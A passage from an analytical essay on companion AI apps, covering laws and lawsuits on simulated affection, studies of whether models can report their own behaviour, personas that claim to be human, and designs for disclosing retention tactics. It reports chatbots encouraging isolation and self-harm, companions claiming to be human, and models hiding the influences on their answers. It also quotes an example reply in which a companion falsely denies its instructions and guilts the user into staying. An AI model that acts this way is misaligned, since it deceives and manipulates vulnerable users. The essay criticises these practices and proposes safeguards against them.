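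Mills describes Connecticut's SB 5 as mainly protecting minors, and mentions neither a duty to explain a companion's affection nor a ban on retention tactics. But this description comes from a short news summary, so the statute could still contain either or both. Oregon's SB 1546 also addresses the risks of chatbots, especially for children, and EPIC cites it as an example of states acting while Congress has not.

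Lawmakers have understandably focused on minors, since adults have a stronger claim to choose a companion AI that acts like a possessive lover. But they have not required companies to tell adults how policy shapes the AI's affection either, though such a notice would interfere with that choice far less than a ban would.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Mills adds that there are specific obligations where emotional attachments might form, but Article 50 itself has no such rule. Mills may be thinking of the European Commission's guidelines or of a separate duty to tell people about systems that try to recognise their emotions.

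Article 5 of the same Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban protects adults as well as children, and it applies to a technique's effects as well as its aims, so a company could violate it without intending harm. However, the technique must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion that persuades an isolated, dependent person to give up her friends or her savings might meet that threshold.

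None of these laws requires a disclosure such as "Leo has no feelings". Legislators have mostly required companies to disclose only that the companion is an AI, which is the easiest fact to state and the one users are most likely to know already.

### What regulators have punished and states have alleged

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025, two years after ordering Replika to stop processing Italians' data. According to Mills, the grounds were inadequate age checks, an insufficient legal basis for handling users' emotional data, and too little openness about how the company used that data, particularly with minors. The authority was enforcing privacy law, not ruling on artificial affection. A company could satisfy all three requirements without telling users why its companion expresses loneliness.

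Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI and its two founders, filed in January 2026, is closer to the subject. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of marketing the app as harmless entertainment while its chatbots encouraged suicide, self-injury and isolation and exposed children to sexual content. The state also alleges that the characters' design "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing" and that false friendship is used to exploit children who can't tell real friends from artificial ones.

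Kentucky quotes the company's own description of its characters as "good at pretending to be real". The quotation supports the claim that the company deliberately made the characters lifelike, but it also shows that the company told people the characters were pretending. Kentucky mainly alleges that the company endangered children and failed to warn families, so it could win without a court deciding whether adults should know who wrote a character's expressions of longing. The company has since gone into bankruptcy.

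Families have brought similar claims. Character.AI settled five wrongful-death suits in January 2026, according to Mills. Settlements can compensate families and change products, but they set no legal precedent. After the first of these suits, several states also opened investigations, which identified potential violations of consumer protection law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

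Some states now allege false compassion as part of a consumer protection claim. In October 2026, Iowa and seven other states filed separate suits against OpenAI. WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports Iowa's allegation that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT.

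Iowa's allegation could lead a court to consider whether simulated warmth can itself mislead a consumer. But the suit also alleges dangerous medical advice and coaching in suicide, and a judge could decide it on those grounds alone. Florida sued OpenAI earlier in the year, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use that suit as a "playbook" whether or not it succeeds.

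### Can a government compel the explanation?

In the United States, a law requiring companies to explain a companion's affection would face a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that video games are protected speech. It has also held that social media platforms exercise protected editorial judgement when they arrange what users see. A companion company can argue that writing a jealous girlfriend character is editorial judgement too. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in general: "What the FTC calls 'steering' is what the Supreme Court calls editing."

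Courts haven't fully accepted that argument for companions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a mother's suit over her son's death declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It is a weak basis for a disclosure law, and it is safer to assume that a companion's words have some protection.

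Even so, governments can make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Szóka and colleagues think the FTC's proposed notices go beyond this, because a company would have to declare itself biased or admit that it doesn't give the best answers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF agree with them about the proposal but not about disclosure in general (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future*, 2026). They argue that a requirement to publish system prompts might be upheld, since the text already exists and publishing it doesn't oblige a company to take sides. They cite a study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts.

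For companions, this would favour a notice that states only a plain fact about the product, such as "We instructed Leo to write after eight hours of silence." A court could well strike down a requirement to say "Leo manipulates you", because it would make the company condemn itself. Adding "because that brings users back" to the first notice is a less clear case. The claim is factual if the company's records confirm it, but people can disagree sincerely about a motive, as Replika's founder and its former head of AI did about erotic role play. The company's motive, which Dana most needs to know, may therefore be the hardest part to compel.

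A legislature could avoid some of the difficulty by requiring companies to disclose test results instead of motives. If a company had tested the timed message and found that it increased return visits, the law could require it to say so. That would give Dana most of what she needs without anyone having to prove an executive's motives. But the rule would miss companies that never run such tests, and it might give others a reason to stop testing.

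Where a notice appears could matter legally as well as emotionally. Requiring Leo to recite the explanation would make a fictional character speak the state's words, whereas a line on the settings page would interfere much less with the story. The free-speech objection is also weaker for messages that sell something. Szóka and colleagues accept that hidden advertising in an AI's answers may be deceptive. A blurred message that the user can pay to see is close to an advertisement, but "I missed you" on its own is harder to classify.

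A ban on guilt-inducing replies may be easier to challenge in court than a required notice, because regulators would have to judge what a character says. Washington would probably argue that it is regulating a technique for keeping children on a product. A company would cite the violent video games case. The outcome will be uncertain until a court rules.

### Fifty sets of rules

Companies also object that they can't follow a different law in every state. The FTC adds that a state law is invalid to the extent it conflicts with federal law, and its proposal names Colorado's law. EPIC replies that only Congress, not a policy statement, can override state law this way, and that attempts in Congress to block state AI laws have failed. EPIC seems right on the legal point, since courts, not the FTC, would decide whether a conflict exists.

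The practical complaint has some force but is easy to exaggerate. EPIC counts around 1,400 AI bills introduced in 2026 and says that more than 80% of such bills go no further than introduction. The laws that require identity notices differ mainly in when the notices must appear. A company could show them to everyone as often as the strictest law requires, though this would interrupt people who don't need them. Rules about what a character may express would be harder to combine, because one state might treat a reply as romance and another might treat it as manipulation. An authorship notice should be relatively easy to standardise, because the company would report the same instruction everywhere.

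The broadest objection to regulation is that it isn't needed. Techdirt points out that the FTC's proposal doesn't identify a single deceived consumer. Szóka and colleagues expect the market to correct itself, since users can ask several AI services the same question and compare the answers. That works reasonably well for a question about history, but Dana can't compare hidden timers, and moving to a competitor would mean leaving Leo. In the farewell experiments, the tactic that kept people longest made them no more inclined to quit, which is another reason to doubt that the market will correct itself.

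But the objection does count against a broad rule. A small developer can't trace every affectionate phrase to its source in the training data, and if a law demanded this, developers would either say nothing or guess. They do know what they wrote into their prompts, which timers they set and what their reward models score. A duty limited to those facts, and to behaviour that affects whether people leave, return or pay, would be much cheaper to comply with and easier for a regulator to check.

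## Whether the model can explain itself, and ways to disclose

If Dana asks Leo why he said he missed her, the model that writes his lines will produce a fluent answer whether or not it has the facts. It has some of them, because it reads the system prompt and Leo's character description before every reply, including any instruction to express longing and the word "insecure". It has no access to the timer, which is separate software, unless the prompt mentions it. It also doesn't see the reward model's scores for its drafts.

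A model has even less access to the company's reasons. It can report whether anyone tested its expressions of longing, and what the test measured, only if the company supplies that information. Models also pick up habits in training, such as ending messages with a question. Researchers have tested whether models can describe such habits correctly, with mixed results.

### What models can report about their own habits

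In some encouraging results, models described their trained behavior without having been trained to describe themselves. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, then asked how they would describe their attitude to lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on examples of insecure computer code could likewise state, "The code I write is insecure".

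Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to make choices using random weights for each feature of the options, then asked the models to rate numerically how heavily they weighed each feature. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.5 between those ratings and the weights behind the models' actual choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Further training on examples of accurate self-description raised it to about 0.75. *Can LLMs Introspect?* casts doubt on whether such results show introspection, because in the tests it examined, a simple statistical tool given only the input did as well as the model. Dana needs an accurate answer more than an introspective one, but a lucky guess is less likely to stay accurate when the company changes something.

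*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes a related test that trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine. Because the preferences belonged to characters, the test is a fair stand-in for a persona. The training data gave the right choices but never described what each character liked. Partway through training, the largest model's choices already matched the intended preferences well (0.82), but its reports of those preferences barely matched its choices (0.25). With more training, the first figure rose to 0.92 and the second to 0.83. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report those preferences.

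Two versions of Leo could therefore treat Dana the same way even if only one explained his habits correctly. She couldn't tell them apart by talking to them, and an update could replace one with the other.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much less self-knowledge when they asked models about their broader tendencies. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations of behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Then they asked each model to predict its own behaviour.

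| What the prediction was based on | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

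The models seem to have described AI assistants in general, with a bias in their own favour. They predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about a generic agent. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. None of the nine evaluations concerned affection, but giving in when a user objects is fairly close to a companion's eagerness to please, and the models almost always denied that they would do it.

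Models do better at explaining a single decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and give their reasons. Other models then predicted what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without reading those reasons. If $A$ is the predictors' accuracy, the value of the reasons is

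$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

so an improvement from 70% to 79% would be a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own reasons were more useful than reasons another model supplied for the same answer. That suggests some inside knowledge. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 let a vehicle hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved.

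A model's explanation can also leave out what influenced its answer. When researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that when models gave one-sided advice against a view the user had expressed, five of the six left their own view unstated 89% to 100% of the time. Dana therefore shouldn't expect Leo to volunteer that something is steering him.

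### Reports of feelings

An experiment by Szeider suggests that a model's claims about its feelings, such as "I missed you," reveal little. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four leading models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and they rated their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They also had a tool that supposedly cleared "processing strain" but didn't help with the task. After using it, the models reported distress 1.17 points lower on average, although the task was still impossible. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. The soothing description alone produced the full drop, and two of the models still showed the effect after being told to ignore such language.

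Szeider leaves open whether the ratings were inaccurate or tracked some internal state that a description can change. Either way, a few words changed what the models reported. A system prompt that describes Leo as pining for Dana could likewise change what he reports, so even a heartfelt answer from him would be poor evidence that anything missed her. Chen and Hiniker note that companions in the app Nika AI write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges, and these entries would be poor evidence for the same reason.

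### Giving the model a record to read from

A company can avoid most of these problems by writing down what it knows and having the model answer from that. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model could describe itself accurately without introspection by looking up a record of its own behaviour. In their tests, a separate model given the same history did at least as well, so the benefit came from the record, whichever model read it. The company could just as well show the record on a settings page, so that users wouldn't have to trust Leo's account.

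A dishonest record would make Leo dishonest too, so outsiders need a way to check it. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers trained many versions of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single add-on to make any of them describe what it had learned. An auditor could attach a similar add-on to a companion's model and compare the model's answers with the company's record. Atkinson and colleagues compared the parts of a model that mattered when it made choices with those that mattered when it described them. The overlap was much greater in models whose descriptions were accurate (0.34 against 0.08). Both methods require access to the model's internal workings, so they could help a regulator or a hired auditor but not Dana.

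### Personas that claim to be human

Some companions don't truthfully answer the much easier question of whether they are human. In November 2026 Phillips, a legal scholar, put that question to chatbots on five apps and published the answers in *The Ticker Tape*. Pi answered, "I'm not a human". One character on Nastia said it was "not quite human", but another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Two Character.AI personas, one of them Oscar Wilde, said they were human, and a time traveller character on Kindroid said it was "mostly" human. A Nomi chatbot answered, "I definitely think I'm human", but later said it couldn't say whether it was truly an AI.

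These are single answers, so they don't show how often each app does this. They also differ in how much they could mislead someone. A person who chooses to talk to an Oscar Wilde character presumably knows that Wilde is dead, but the character who claimed to be flesh and blood offered no such clue. Character.AI also displays "This is A.I." in its chat window, so a user there can see a false answer alongside an accurate label.

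In larger tests, models disclosed that they were AI less often when they had a role to play. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, used questions that people in 49 countries had written to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The 17 text models tested gave a clear admission to between 8% and 92% of direct questions, depending on the model. Under extra pressure, six of the best text and voice models disclosed that they were AI 75% to 91% of the time with no role to play, and 52% to 78% with one. Telling them to "Always stay in character" lowered the rates further, and adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" cut them to between 3% and 27%.

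Telling a model to disclose that it is an AI doesn't reliably override an instruction to hide it. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to prompts that also told the model to hide it, and disclosure stayed below 25%. They recommend training the model to be honest, or adding a filter that detects questions about identity and corrects the answer. Newer models may already do better, but a company could run the same test on its personas before releasing them.

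Gausen and colleagues would let a companion keep its role in the meantime. They distinguish "Are you human?", which a companion should always answer truthfully, from "Are you my girlfriend?", to which a persona may say yes because girlfriend is a role it can play. "Do you really miss me?" fits neither category well. The question isn't about what Leo is, and a yes could be part of the role, but Dana may be asking because she left a restaurant early.

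### Six ways to tell the user

A company that wanted to tell Dana has several places to do it.

| Method | What Dana learns | Cost to immersion | How it fails | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at sign-up | The company sets some of Leo's feelings to bring users back | Low, because the story hasn't started | She forgets it, or Leo changes later | Anyone can see the notice, but confirming it takes company records |
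| Settings page | Which traits she chose, which the company set, and why | Low, because she decides when to look | She never opens it, or the reasons are vague | An auditor with the prompts, code and test results |
| Published prompts | The exact instructions | Low unless she reads her own companion's script | They omit timers, training and usually reasons | Anyone can read them, but outsiders can't confirm that they are in use |
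| Notice of personality changes | What will change, when and why | Moderate, since it may make her fear losing him | The company decides what counts as a change | Outsiders, by repeating the same tests over time |
| Answer outside the character | The answer to what she asked | A short break that she starts herself | She doesn't ask, or the model misreads her or invents an answer | Anyone can test whether it answers, but confirming the content takes company records |
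| Note when retention behaviour occurs | This particular message serves to keep her | High, because it interrupts close moments | It flags ordinary affection or misses subtle pressure | Testers can try known cases, and auditors can compare notes with logs |

A sign-up notice is cheap and reaches every user. Frei and Sparzynski describe a bill proposed in North Carolina that would go further by requiring users to acknowledge that the companion is a statistical model without emotions such as love or lust. That would still be nature disclosure, though a company could use the same screen to explain the timer. The notice may have less effect after months of conversation. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare the impression that fluent text has a mind behind it to seeing a face in a cloud, which people can keep seeing even when they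 know no face is there.

A settings page can be more specific. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) proposes an "empathy label" that would always display how empathetic a chatbot is set to be. Users could expand it to see what behaviour to expect and whether the setting is a general default or applies only to the current session. The proposal is about privacy, but it would suit Leo with one addition, the company's reason. His page might include these entries:

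| What Leo does | Where it comes from | Why the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages you after eight hours and says he missed you | We set this | It brings users back. You can turn it off |
| Acts jealous | You chose this | You asked for it |
| Often ends with a question | We did not write this instruction, but our training rewards replies that users answer | It lengthens conversations |
| Sometimes sounds reproachful | We don't know. It may come from his description or from fiction | We have not tested its effect |

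"We don't know" is an acceptable entry if it is true, but it would also be the easiest one to abuse, so an auditor should be able to ask what the company has done to find out. A page that people like may not protect them. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested an interface that showed people the likely traits of a persona they were designing. Their trust went up, but it was unclear whether their behavior changed. A page like Leo's should therefore put the off switch beside the explanation.

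*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports that most developers keep their prompts confidential, though some have published them, sometimes after public pressure. *AISPA* (2026) accepts that secrecy is partly legitimate because it protects products from attack and guards design choices. It proposes auditing prompts on users' behalf and perhaps certifying those that meet a standard. This seems to suit companion AIs better than publishing everything, since Dana may not want to read the instructions behind her companion's affection.

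Even a published prompt may not be the one in use. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that companies can revise prompts rapidly and often do so as quick fixes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering users was the one described in the provider's safety documents. Users can't rely much on a model's name either, since DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times.

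That makes notice of changes important, and it is also the method outsiders can check best. A tester can say goodbye to a companion 200 times before an update and 200 times after it, and count how often it pleads with the tester to stay. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a measured drift in behaviour, new capabilities or the replacement of a component should trigger disclosure. Under this rule, an update that made Leo needier would require a notice even if nobody had intended that effect. However, six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or might otherwise discourage outside testing.

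An answer outside the character does little harm because Dana decides when to break the story. But she has to ask, and people are often indirect. In *RealityTest*, people asked outright whether they were talking to a human or an AI in only 31% of the questions they wrote. Others were more like "Are you married?" With a button labelled "Ask outside the story", Dana could ask more easily, and the model would no longer have to infer whether she was sincere. Gausen and colleagues rejected a universal safe word for identity questions, partly because inexperienced users wouldn't know it and attackers would know exactly what to disable. A visible button in a single app avoids the first problem, and the second matters less when the company wants users to get the answer.

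The most direct method would be to attach a note to retention behaviour, but this would also be the hardest to get right. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour, includes a label for replies that use strategies to keep the user engaged beyond answering or clarifying the question. That label could apply to nearly everything Leo says, since people don't usually talk to a lover for direct answers. A narrower detector might catch pleas to stay when the user says goodbye. But a company that can recognise a plea well enough to label it can also stop the app from sending it, which would help Dana more.

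Timed messages are an exception because they don't need a detector. The app already records the timer firing, so it could add the word "scheduled" to the notification, with a link to the settings page. Dana would see the label before deciding whether to leave the restaurant. It would reduce immersion slightly every time, but users who hated it could hide it or turn off the messages.

### "Do you really miss me?"

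Suppose Dana has changed Leo's description to "jealous" and the company has given the model the facts on his settings page. She can ask the same question in at least three ways.

In the first conversation, Leo plays a lighthouse keeper and Dana plays a ship's captain. Her character drops her bag on the step and asks, "Do you really miss me?" He can answer, "Every night. I counted the ships that weren't yours and hated all of them." This is true within the story. It gives Dana the jealousy she asked for without demanding anything of her outside the story, and a disclaimer would answer a question she hadn't asked.

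Another evening, Dana comes home from dinner with a friend and types the same question without any story around it. She might be flirting or sincerely asking. A reasonable reply would be, "Leo did, and he's jealous of your friend. If you're asking outside the story, tell me and I'll explain what I know about why he says it." Using Leo's name instead of "I" marks the first sentence as fiction. With the second, she can ask for the truth, and it takes her only a moment to read if she doesn't want it. If she had mentioned leaving early or renewing her subscription, the model should skip the offer and treat the question as sincere.

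On a third evening, she presses the button and writes, "Do you really miss me? I left dinner early because of your message." The answer appears in a plain panel under the company's name:

> The model that writes Leo wasn't running while you were away, so it wasn't missing you. The app messaged you because eight hours had passed, and the company's instructions were to have Leo say he missed you. The company does this because it brings users back. You chose to have Leo act jealous. You can turn off timed messages here, or return to the story whenever you like.

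The company can document the basis for every sentence in the reply. The reply doesn't claim that training explains Leo's exact wording, or that AI systems can never have feelings, since the model can't settle that question. It also doesn't apologise in Leo's voice or ask Dana to forgive him, because either could draw her back into looking after him. The design guidance in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) concerns teenagers, but it similarly advises against implying that an AI has needs the user must satisfy.

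If the company hadn't given its reasons, the model could only say, "My instructions have Leo say he missed you after a gap. I don't know why the company wrote them." If the instructions were confidential, it could tell her that it had instructions it couldn't show her, but it couldn't say that it had none.

A bad reply might sound more honest than any of these:

> I'm an AI, so I know how this sounds, but I've looked inside myself, and nobody told me to miss you. It's real. I hope you won't stay out so long next time.

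Leo truthfully admits to being an AI, which makes the rest easier to believe. "I've looked inside myself" claims a kind of self-knowledge that the tests give little reason to trust. "Nobody told me to miss you" is false, and the model could have discovered that by reading its prompt. In the last sentence, Leo uses Dana's sincere question to keep her at home.

A confession can be just as unreliable. If Dana wrote, "Admit it, they trained you to manipulate me", a model inclined to agree with users might reply, "You're right, they did", even though the company's record lists only a timer, a line in a prompt and a reward for replies that users answer. The model should tell her about those and let her decide whether to call them manipulation.
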